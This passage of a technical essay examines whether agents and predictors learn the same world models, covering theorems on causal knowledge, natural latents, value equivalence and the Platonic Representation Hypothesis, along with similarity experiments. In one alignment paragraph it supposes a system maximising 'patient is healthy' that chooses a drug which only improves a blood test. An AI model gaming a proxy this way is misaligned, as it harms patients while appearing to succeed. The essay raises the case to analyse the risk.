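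Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a) with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P = 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth up to 101 determines P to within 0.07. So does an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if it maintains a low success rate on very long tasks.

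The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot presses one of two buttons to choose its goal for the next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so when r = 2 the best robot chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 0.65, so when r = 3 it chooses "at most three". The switch shows that the median number of openings is three, which puts P near 0.3. With 100 pushes the switch would come at 30 and give P to within about 0.01.

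Short-sighted agents don't have to learn these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability if it pursues only goals it must reach on the next step. If pushing the door works more often than kicking it, the agent should push, whether the chances are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Longer goals make the agent compare different combinations of successes and failures, and those comparisons depend on the probabilities themselves.

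Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could pursue longer goals, and the model recovered from their choices became more accurate, with an average error that fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement, but good average performance was enough to recover the model. The agents had learned from records of random actions, not from actions they had chosen in pursuit of the goals. As in the earlier theorem, agents needed the model to do many things, regardless of who had collected the data.

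Transition probabilities are not a full causal model. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. Richens and colleagues note that the transition probabilities almost always fit an arrow from Y to X equally well. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which direction is right, but if somebody intervened on X or Y directly, it would need to know the direction. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The agent can also ignore very rare transitions if its goals are short or its failure rate is above zero.

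### Goals about things the agent cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, so their theorem does not cover latent variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. If the robot at the sticky door has to choose between "the next push succeeds", which has a chance of 0.3, and "the next three pushes all fail", which has a chance of 0.7³ = 0.343, it should choose the three failures. If the alternative is four failures, with a chance of 0.7⁴ = 0.240, it should choose the success. These two choices are enough to place P between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks roughly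 as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can press the right button and then move at random, and it will eventually make the required pushes without knowing when. It only needs to know which goal is more likely to succeed, and its choice of button reveals that. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves and the agent isn't penalized for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a completely hidden world could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about that world.

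This limits what reward can teach. Rewarding a robot for opening the sticky door requires a sensor or a person that can tell whether the door opened. A latent variable that nobody can measure can affect the robot's reward only through things that somebody can measure, so the robot needs to represent it only as far as doing so helps with those things.

### Models that only need to get values right

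An agent with few goals may do well with a model that is wrong about almost everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. Many agents plan by estimating the *value* of each state, meaning the total reward they can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the agent improves its estimate for state s by a *Bellman update*:

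new estimate for s = average over π's actions and their results of [reward + γ v(next state)],

where γ, which is less than 1, is the discount on later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them.

Suppose that opening a door leads half the time to an empty room worth 0 and half the time to a room with a charger worth 10. A model that always predicts a corridor worth 5 gives the same average value. It is always wrong about what is behind the door, but an agent that plans with these values loses nothing by using it. If the agent then gets a second task, in which both rooms are worth 10 and the corridor is worth 0, the model predicts a value of 0 instead of 10, and planning with it can lead the agent to choose a worse action.

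Each new task can rule out more false models this way. Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true one is left, and they bound how fast it shrinks. For example, an environment with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities. Requiring a model to give correct updates for two sufficiently different policies and five independent functions can leave up to 100 degrees of freedom, while using ten independent functions leaves none.

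This agrees with the theorem about long-term goals, since both results imply that an agent with enough varied tasks must get the transition probabilities right. Value equivalence also shows how much an agent with only a few tasks can get wrong. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats this room for error as an advantage, because an agent with a small network can use its capacity for what affects the task. A model trained to predict every detail may use that capacity on irrelevant ones. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best-predicting model in a limited class can give wrong values even when another model in the class would give the right ones.

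### What MuZero learns

MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, uses a similar idea. It plans with a model of the game that is trained to predict only rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of moves, not what the board or screen will look like.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They used each agent's learned model to predict the total reward from a sequence of actions and compared the prediction with the actual total. The models were very accurate a step or two ahead, but their errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agents' own policies. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in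 training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agents learned later, which limits how far an agent can improve by planning.

He and colleagues also let the agents plan without the learned preferences that normally guide MuZero's search towards promising moves. This free search worked with a perfect model, but with the learned model it worked only partly for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. Besides saving time, the learned preferences seem to keep the search among moves for which the model is accurate.

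These results show that a successful agent's model can be of little use for behavior unlike its own. They don't show that training on values was the cause. The agents' data contained few examples of the moves they avoided, which would also harm a model trained to predict the screen. He et al. did not train such a model for comparison, and they warn against applying their conclusions to systems with additional training objectives. Each agent also had only one task, so these failures don't contradict the theorem about agents with many goals.

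### Which training goals reward a causal model

A predictor's training goal can reward causal knowledge too, though sometimes only slightly. Suppose the barometer log notes the days when somebody held the needle down. A predictor that ignores these notes will expect storms on 80 per cent of those days, when the true figure is 24 per cent. Under the usual logarithmic loss, this mistake adds about 0.73 to the loss on each such day. If somebody holds the needle down on only one day in 1,000, the average loss rises by 0.0007, compared with an unavoidable loss of about 0.36. The best predictor will use the notes, but one that stops improving slightly too early may not.

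An agent could have even less to gain from learning what causes storms. If its reward depends on carrying an umbrella on stormy days, and nobody ever touches the barometer, it can treat a low reading as the cause without losing any reward. If it can move the needle and is rewarded for preventing storms, it only has to learn to leave the needle alone.

The following table assumes that the data contain the necessary evidence and that training finds a solution with the best possible score.

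| Training goal | What the learner must get right | What it may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict observations in one regime | How often each observation occurs | Any causal question that observation leaves open |
| Predict an outcome well enough to make the best decisions under all local interventions | The causal model of everything that influences the outcome | Variables that don't influence it |
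| Get the most reward on one task | Which actions are best in the situations it meets | Most other effects of its actions |
| Reach any goal on the next step | Which action is most likely to succeed | How likely it is to succeed |
| Reach many long-term goals in a fully visible environment | The probabilities of the results of its actions | Causal arrows within a single time step |
| Give correct values for a few policies and tasks | Average values | What will actually happen |

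Neither systems that predict nor systems that act always need the most causal knowledge. A predictor trained on records of many kinds of intervention may have more reason to learn a causal model than a robot trained on one task, while a robot that must handle unfamiliar tools, damaged joints and changing instructions may have more reason to learn one than a predictor trained only on data from ordinary days.

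Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule. A system can receive data that settle a causal question without being rewarded for representing the answer. A more defensible version is that training favours a causal distinction when the data identify it and errors about it are serious and frequent enough to affect the system's score. This version no longer favours agents. A narrowly trained agent may even represent less than a predictor with the same data, because the agent only has to account for what affects its reward, while the predictor has to account for everything it sees.

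## What follows for the claim that minds share natural abstractions

Three of the argument's four premises hold only in some cases, so the argument fails to show that agents and predictors end up with different concepts, though they might for other reasons. Two theories predict instead that different minds will arrive at much the same concepts: a theorem about natural latents, which grew out of Wentworth's programme, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is about neural networks. Both assume that learners face a single distribution of observations, but an agent changes that distribution when it acts.

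### The natural latent theorem

In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob watch the same long series of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large, messy neural network. Their predictions match, but their models might have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be.

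Split the series into two parts, X₁ (the first 500 rolls) and X₂ (the next 500). The theorem uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables:* Alice and Bob give the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation:* given the value of the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The die's bias nearly satisfies both. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next 500 rolls from the first 500, and either set of 500 gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is similar. Measuring any one chunk gives the temperature of the rest, and two distant chunks have little else in common.

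If Alice's latent variable is natural, then by the theorem it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation, whether or not Bob's is natural. The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her latent from either part, as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), and always gets the same answer. Bob agrees with her about the observables, so he also expects the two calculations to match every time. Given any one value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, since otherwise learning one would help predict the other. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines exactly one value of Alice's.

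Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediating latent is guaranteed to be a function of any other mediator only if it is natural. Suppose Alice wants her mediating latent to be a function of whatever mediator Bob chooses. Bob could choose X₁, which trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could choose X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

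Real cases are approximate, and the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results nearly always match, so knowing the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first result to within 0.12 bits, or 0.058 with a more careful calculation.

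This result is strong because someone studying Bob's network can apply it while knowing very little about how the network works. If she finds a set of internal activations that mediates between the two halves of the series, those activations must encode the die's bias, possibly along with much else. If she can also estimate the activations from either half alone, they encode nothing about the series beyond the bias.

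But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network contains a tidy mediator, and Bob might just memorise the first 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell expect a system with limited internal bandwidth to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator. That expectation about training is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

The theorem also establishes less than the theorems on interventions do, because it shows that two latents carry the same information but not that they share the same coordinates. If two cameras both see a lamp clearly, the pair (position, brightness) is natural between the two images, but so is the pair you get by rotating those coordinates 45 degrees, since each pair can be computed from the other.

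### One bit with two possible causes

Agreement on observables requires only that Alice and Bob have the same distribution over X₁ and X₂, so they can still disagree about what would happen if somebody changed X₁.

Suppose a shop has an electronic sign at the front door and another at the back. Each morning both show "open" or both show "closed", with equal probability. In one version of the shop, a switch in the office sets both signs. In the other, the front sign shows one of the two words at random and the back sign copies it.

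| | A switch sets both signs | The front sign sets the back sign |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary days, the signs match | Always | Always |
| Natural latent | What both signs show | What both signs show |
| If somebody sets the front sign to "open", the back sign shows "open" | Half the time | Always |

The natural latent is the same single bit in both shops. It satisfies mediation because, once the bit is known, neither sign gives any further information about the other. It satisfies redundancy because the bit can be read from either sign. If Alice believes a switch controls both signs and Bob believes one sign copies the other, their latents translate into each other perfectly, but Alice and Bob still give different advice to a manager who wants to change the back sign from the front door.

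Wentworth and Lorell's proof doesn't determine the effects of every intervention, but by the causal hierarchy theorem, no result that starts from one distribution over observations could. Two minds can therefore share a natural latent and still disagree about how to use it.

### What happens when an agent resets the sign

Now put an agent in the shop where the office switch sets both signs. On half of the days, chosen at random, it resets the front sign by tossing a coin. The front sign then matches the switch on all the untouched days and on half of the others, or 75 per cent of the time. Given the front sign, the remaining uncertainty about the switch is

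−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

After the agent interferes, mediation still holds exactly, because the switch determines the back sign, but redundancy fails. The theorem now guarantees very little. Bob could use the front sign as his mediator, and it leaves 0.81 of the switch's single bit undetermined, up from zero before the agent interfered.

Smaller amounts of interference do less damage:

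| Share of days with a reset | Signs match | Uncertainty about the switch, given the front sign | Information the signs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.045 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 95% | 0.286 bits | 0.714 bits |
| 50% | 75% | 0.811 bits | 0.189 bits |

The blog post *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, which uses almost the same set-up, stresses how fragile the exact version is. Even rare resets reduce the largest variable that an observer can read with certainty from either sign alone from one bit to zero. The approximate version degrades slowly, so the theory has to rely on it.

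In the other shop, where the back sign copies the front one, the same resets do no harm. The back sign also copies whatever the agent chooses, so the signs always match and the bit they display is still natural. The agent can therefore tell the two shops apart by whether its resets break the redundancy. In the first shop, the agent loses a shared concept by making these resets, but it also learns from them how that shop works.

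A defender of natural abstractions has two good replies. The first is to condition on whether the agent reset the sign that day, which the agent knows. On days without a reset the old bit is exactly natural, and on reset days the signs have nothing in common, so no shared variable is missing. If a record of the resets accompanies each sign, all the data together even have an exact natural latent, namely whether the agent reset the sign and, if it didn't, what both signs show.

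*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* supports this reply with a theorem. If a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and small changes in the mixture's proportions don't affect how natural it is, then it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. The proof also shows that the redundancy error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. In the shop, given the front sign, the uncertainty about the switch is 0 bits on ordinary days and 1 bit on reset days, so the pooled figure must be at least 0.5. A learner that wants concepts it can carry from one regime to another should look for latents that pass this test, which the position of the switch fails.

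This reply works only if the pooled records are labelled. Without labels, a predictor is in the same position as the reader of the unlabelled barometer log and may find no clean shared bit.

The second reply is that most things people have words for leave traces in far more than two places. Suppose the switch sets 100 signs, and the agent resets each one independently on half of the days. Any single sign is a poor guide to the switch. But if the signs are split into two groups of 50, the majority in either group matches the switch on all but about one day in 12,000. Each group leaves less than 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so redundancy is almost perfect again. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way for the die too, because it gives much better error bounds. A comment quoted in *natural latents the math* makes a related point about averages over groups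 of people. The average has to remain stable when one person is dropped from the sample, though any one person can vary a lot.

An agent that nudges a few atoms won't disturb the concept of temperature, and one that repaints a single car won't disturb the concept of a car. The reply is weaker for variables that leave only a few traces, or for an agent that can change most of the traces at once. It also restores only the variable, not the causal relations among its traces, because their agreement without intervention, however many there are, doesn't show whether changing one would change the others.

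### Minds that almost agree

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly about the observables, but an agent and a predictor have different histories and will rarely do so.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two agents whose distributions are close can have very different natural latents. Suppose a cable carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's opinion a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet by the usual measure of distance between distributions, Alice and Bob are only about 50 bits apart. A short test message would supply the 50 bits of evidence needed to bring either of them round to the other's opinion.

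It isn't obvious that this is a flaw. One commenter on the post compares it to a neuroscientist who reads a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain and rightly reorganises everything she knows. The same commenter suggests that the problem is the measure of distance. People want abstractions that help them control the world, so two distributions should count as close only if they lead to similar policies, and such a measure would have to account for interventions. The commenter also doubts that a realistic agent would blend the two hypotheses. It would more likely keep a separate set of latents for each, along with a probability that each is right. This generalises the first reply about the shop.

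Two minds may also see different parts of a situation. In an example from *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, Alice and Bob watch an elephant in a room through cameras in opposite corners. For any concept, the post proves that

(what Alice's view alone leaves out about the concept) + (what Bob's view alone leaves out about the concept) = (information the concept carries about both views together − information the views share) + (information the views share that the concept does not explain).

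This rule holds for the shop with resets on half of the days. The front sign leaves out 0.81 bits of the switch's position and the back sign leaves out none. The right-hand side is 1 − 0.19 + 0 = 0.81.

For two views with a joint Gaussian distribution, the post works out the full trade-off. When the views are nearly identical, a concept that explains all their agreement still contains about half a bit that neither view supplies alone. Even the best compromise leaves errors of about a fifth of a bit, which is small for a rich concept but large for one that contains only a bit or two. When the views overlap little, hardly any shared concept is worth having. So a robot that works by touch and a predictor that reads captions may fail to share a concept because they observe different things, even if neither has ever intervened.

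### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the real world. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same events.

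Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice among solutions that fit the data. The first reason agrees with the results on value equivalence, where each extra task ruled out more false models. But it gives no reason to expect narrow systems to converge, and Huh and colleagues accept that they may not.

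They also offer an idealised proof. The world is a sequence of discrete events. Each sense, such as vision or language, gives every event its own distinct observation, so nothing is lost or confused. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they came from nearby moments or from unrelated ones. It does this by giving each observation a vector and comparing the vectors by their dot product. With unlimited data and perfect training, the dot product of the vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant,

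log [P(a and b occur close together) / (P(a) P(b))].

This quantity is the *pointwise mutual information* of a and b. Suppose rain makes up 10 per cent of moments and umbrellas going up another 10 per cent, and 5 per cent of nearby pairs are rain followed by an umbrella. The ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. A learner that sees only pictures gets 1.6 for a picture of rain and a picture of an umbrella, and a learner that sees only words gets 1.6 for the corresponding words, because the words occur together exactly as often as the events do. The two learners therefore agree about how similar any two events are, although neither has seen the other's data.

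Huh and colleagues worry most about the one-to-one assumption. A sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that when observations lose information, two models may converge only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps, which is much like the result about the elephant.

The more important assumption here is that both learners draw on the same sequence of events, which includes an agent's actions. In the barometer log, storms come on 80 per cent of low-reading days and 24 per cent of all days, a ratio of 3.3, so the pointwise mutual information of a low reading and a storm on the same day is 1.20. Suppose another learner's log also includes an equal number of days when the needle was held down, and these days are not labelled. That learner sees storms on 33 per cent of low-reading days, so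 the ratio falls to 1.4 and the pointwise mutual information to 0.33. Both learners could meet every other condition of the proof and still disagree about how closely barometers and storms are related.

The learner in the proof also ignores the order of events. Rain followed by an umbrella counts the same as an umbrella followed by rain, so the representation discards the order that Dummett's trees would have used to tell causes from effects. The proof doesn't apply to language models, which do use order because they predict what comes next.

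### The objection from missing interventions

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues against two readings of the hypothesis on causal grounds. On the strict reading, the shared representation contains everything a system needs to answer any question, including questions about interventions. Thomas replies that observations alone can't answer all such questions, as in the example of the two shops.

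On the relaxed reading, the shared representation needs no causal content, and a separate component that uses it supplies the causal assumptions. Thomas thinks this division is unstable. Training both parts together on causal questions will probably change the representation to suit those questions, and it may then no longer match the representations of systems without that training. He also suspects that the convergence seen so far reflects the networks' shared training methods more than reality.

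His reply to the strict reading is correct, but Huh and colleagues propose only a shared *statistical* model. Two learners could converge perfectly on such a model and neither know what would happen if somebody reset the sign. The objection therefore limits the value of convergence but doesn't show that convergence won't happen. It also overlooks the interventions that training data record.

The point about the relaxed reading is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. In the two-bar experiment, a system trained only to control the button does not need the vertical bar and might stop representing it, while a predictor needs both bars. The causal coarsening theorem limits how much the two systems can differ, since the predictor nearly always makes every distinction the agent makes, but they would still treat different pairs of images as similar.

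### A proof for joint-embedding models

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, set out to prove the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which are networks that learn by giving similar representations to related views. Their theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states and that each sense gives every state a distinct observation. The networks train on pairs of related observations, and all the senses must pair the same states with the same frequencies. The best solution for such a set of pairs must also be unique up to a rotation. Under these assumptions, networks trained separately on different senses learn the same representation, up to a rotation.

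In the proof, the networks all solve the same problem in different notation. If that problem has a single solution up to rotation, they must all find it. Balestriero and LeCun show when the solution is unique in this sense for one common kind of training. The states can be drawn as points, with a stronger link between two states the more often they appear as a pair. A network with k outputs learns the k patterns that vary least across strong links. The solution is unique up to rotation if the kth pattern varies strictly less across these links than the next one.

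Li (2026) objected within weeks, in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. Balestriero and LeCun describe good training pairs as two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. But in their idealised world, both observations are of the same state, so no pair links different states and all patterns are equally good.

Take three equally likely scenes (rain, sun and snow) and a network with a single output, which must have mean zero and variance 1:

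| | Rain | Sun | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Each network gives the same output for two views of the same scene, so both networks score perfectly. But their outputs are uncorrelated with each other. Each output is a single number, so the only possible rotation is a change of sign, which doesn't make them match. Li calculates that with 60 states and eight outputs, the perfect solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations account for only 28 of those dimensions.

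Li doesn't claim that the theorem is false. It holds when the pairs link different but related states, and the uniqueness condition can then be true. Klindt and colleagues' proof works because its pairs are successive moments, between which the latent variables partly change. If nothing changed, every encoder would be equally good there too. The objection doesn't refute Balestriero and LeCun's experiments either, but those fall outside the theorem, because their captions describe only part of each image and different scenes can share a caption.

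Even where the theorem holds, it covers few agents. Balestriero and LeCun exclude models that predict one representation from another using an action, which is how most controlled world models work. They also point out that a model acting through a camera must track its viewpoint. No caption determines the viewpoint, so no rotation can match that part of the model to a language model. An agent's policy also helps determine which states follow which. A second theorem bounds the mismatch when two networks' pairs differ, but only if every state is equally common in both sets of data. An agent that prefers some places to others would break that condition.

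### Three positions on what minds share

The most optimistic position is that predictors and agents fully converge, coming to share both the variables and their causal roles. Full convergence doesn't require every mind to have every concept. *Natural Abstractions* breaks the hypothesis into smaller claims, one of which is that different minds learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, one mind may track a gear's speed and another its temperature. Another claim is that the available abstractions are roughly discrete, so minds don't each form their own blend of speed and temperature.

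The strongest argument for full convergence is that large models learn from records of so many interventions, by so many people with different tools, that representations with blended variables or wrong causal arrows no longer fit the data. The identifiability theorems show that this can happen in principle, and training on a wide range of tasks favors models that use this evidence. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that, up to a rotation, the internal vectors of vision and language models affect their outputs in roughly the same way. This similarity goes beyond how the models represent data, but it concerns interventions on the models, not on the world. If full convergence is right, a researcher who finds the concept "sign" in a pretrained model can also rely on the model's predictions about what happens when somebody changes a sign. Full convergence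 is most plausible for systems that people have often tampered with and written about, such as medicines, engines and computer programs.

A more cautious position is that minds share variables but may give them different causal roles. The two shops support this position best, because the natural latent theorem guarantees the shared bit but does not determine the effect of a reset. Concepts with many copies, such as temperature, should be especially easy for predictors and agents to share. On this view, a researcher can expect to find many human concepts in a pretrained model and should test separately what the model predicts will happen when someone acts on them. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that most recent methods for extracting concepts implicitly assume that learning reverses the process by which the world generates observations. A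 method can find the right variable even when the model has the causal directions in that process wrong.

The distinction matters for alignment. Suppose a developer finds the concept "patient is healthy" in a model and builds a system to maximise it. The concept may track health accurately in every ordinary record. But if the model misrepresents how health relates to a blood test, the system might choose a drug that improves the test result and does nothing for the patient.

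The third position is that only agents with similar powers to act will converge. It fits the two robots that divided the same lamp differently because they had different levers, and the two doctors who found opposite effects of total cholesterol because they used different treatments. A person, a crane and a bacterium are unlikely to agree about which objects are heavy. Landau and Keren (2026) give this position some philosophical support in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to certain patterns of light, and perhaps to horses in the dark, so correlation alone can't determine what the state represents. On the theories they favour, what it represents depends partly on what the system does with it. Two networks could then have matching geometry and still represent different things, if one uses the state to steer and the other uses it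 to finish sentences.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "represents", but a researcher needs only a reliable correlation to tell from a network's activity whether a dog is present. The evidence from levers is also weaker than it looks, because the robots' disagreement disappeared when they pooled their records. The position is strongest for coarse variables like total cholesterol, because pooling the doctors' records wouldn't give total cholesterol a single effect. The doctors might therefore reasonably keep different concepts for different work.

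If the third position is right, pretrained language models are less worrying than one might expect. They never handle objects, but people who do wrote most of their training data, so a model can learn from that text roughly what people find too heavy to lift. It is more likely to miss concepts that people use without writing about them, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Systems that learn mainly from their own actions, using tools no person has had, are more likely to form unfamiliar concepts. An agent that manages a power grid by making thousands of adjustments a second might have accurate and useful concepts that match no human word.

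The second position seems the safest general assumption. Full convergence requires evidence about interventions on every system in question, and for many systems nobody has recorded any. Learners can take more from other agents' records, and more variables are natural for every observer, than the third position implies. A researcher who finds a human concept in a pretrained model should therefore treat the concept's causal role as an open question, and test it by comparing the model's predictions with the results of interventions absent from its training data.

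## Experiments comparing predictors with systems that act

Researchers have started to test whether systems that control robots or game characters represent things the same way as systems that only predict. Three studies from 2026 found some agreement. But in their main experiments, the systems learned from existing recordings instead of choosing actions as they learned. The results are therefore better evidence about how training for control shapes a representation than about what a learner gains from its own interventions.

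### How to compare two networks

Comparing two networks' internal vectors number by number would be meaningless. The vectors may have different lengths, and nothing makes the tenth number in one correspond to the tenth number in the other. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and check which inputs each network places close together. Let N_A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A, and N_B(i) the k closest in network B. With n inputs, the *nearest-neighbour overlap* is

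overlap = (1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where the sum runs over all the inputs. Suppose each network represents five objects by a single number, and k = 2:

| Object | Network A | Network B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 0 | glass, bowl | bowl, glass | 2 |
| Glass | 1 | 5 | cup, bowl | knife, fork | 0 |
| Bowl | 3 | 1 | glass, cup | cup, glass | 2 |
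| Knife | 7 | 7 | fork, bowl | fork, glass | 1 |
| Fork | 9 | 8 | knife, bowl | knife, glass | 1 |

The networks share six neighbours out of ten, so the overlap is 0.6, only slightly above the k/(n − 1) = 0.5 that two unrelated networks would average. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, used 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10, which lowers the chance level to about 0.01.

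Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), also uses distances. It measures how similarly each network represents every pair of inputs, then scores how closely the two sets of similarities match, giving 1 if they are proportional. Stretching the large distances in one network can lower CKA even if every input keeps the same neighbours.

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher cuts both networks at some depth and connects the front of one to the back of the other through a small adapter. The researcher then trains only the adapter. If the combined network performs well, the adapter has translated the first network's vectors into a form the second can use. A failure is harder to interpret, because the adapter may have been too simple.

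### Chance agreement and the level of detail

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise even when networks are not becoming more alike. Unrelated networks score above zero on the similarity measure CKA, and this chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in their vectors divided by the number of inputs. Wider networks therefore look more similar. Deeper networks also look more similar, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and having more layers makes a high score by chance more likely.

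Their remedy is to shuffle which caption belongs to which picture and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, and afterwards only 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about distances.

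In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question the conclusion about distances. The threshold for a best match depends on the layers with the highest chance level, and that level can rise with model size faster than the score does. In the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85, though there were only three sizes. In the Pythia family, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. It is therefore still unclear whether distances also converge.

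The trend in neighbours is not completely secure either. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, overlap with vision models rose with size when Shi and colleagues first clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell without clipping. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports evidence of large-scale agreement, based on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. This evidence largely overlaps with the evidence from neighbours, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

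The agreement also seems to be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest items and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, the nearest item to a picture of a car may be any other car, but in a large set the vision model's nearest item is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1 per cent of the set instead of the nearest ten items. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports similar stability on another set of images.

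Shi and colleagues explain that comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions as the set grows. But the decline in agreement also depends on the models, since it was almost absent between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Vision and language models seem to agree about broad categories and differ on details. This weakens the claim of a single shared representation more than it weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns only high-level concepts.

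### An imitator in a grid world

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small room. The agent sees the part of the room near it and can turn, move forward, and pick up, drop or open things. A network turns each instruction into a vector, and another part of the agent combines that vector with the image to choose an action. The instruction network started with no knowledge of language, so only the training to act shaped its vectors.

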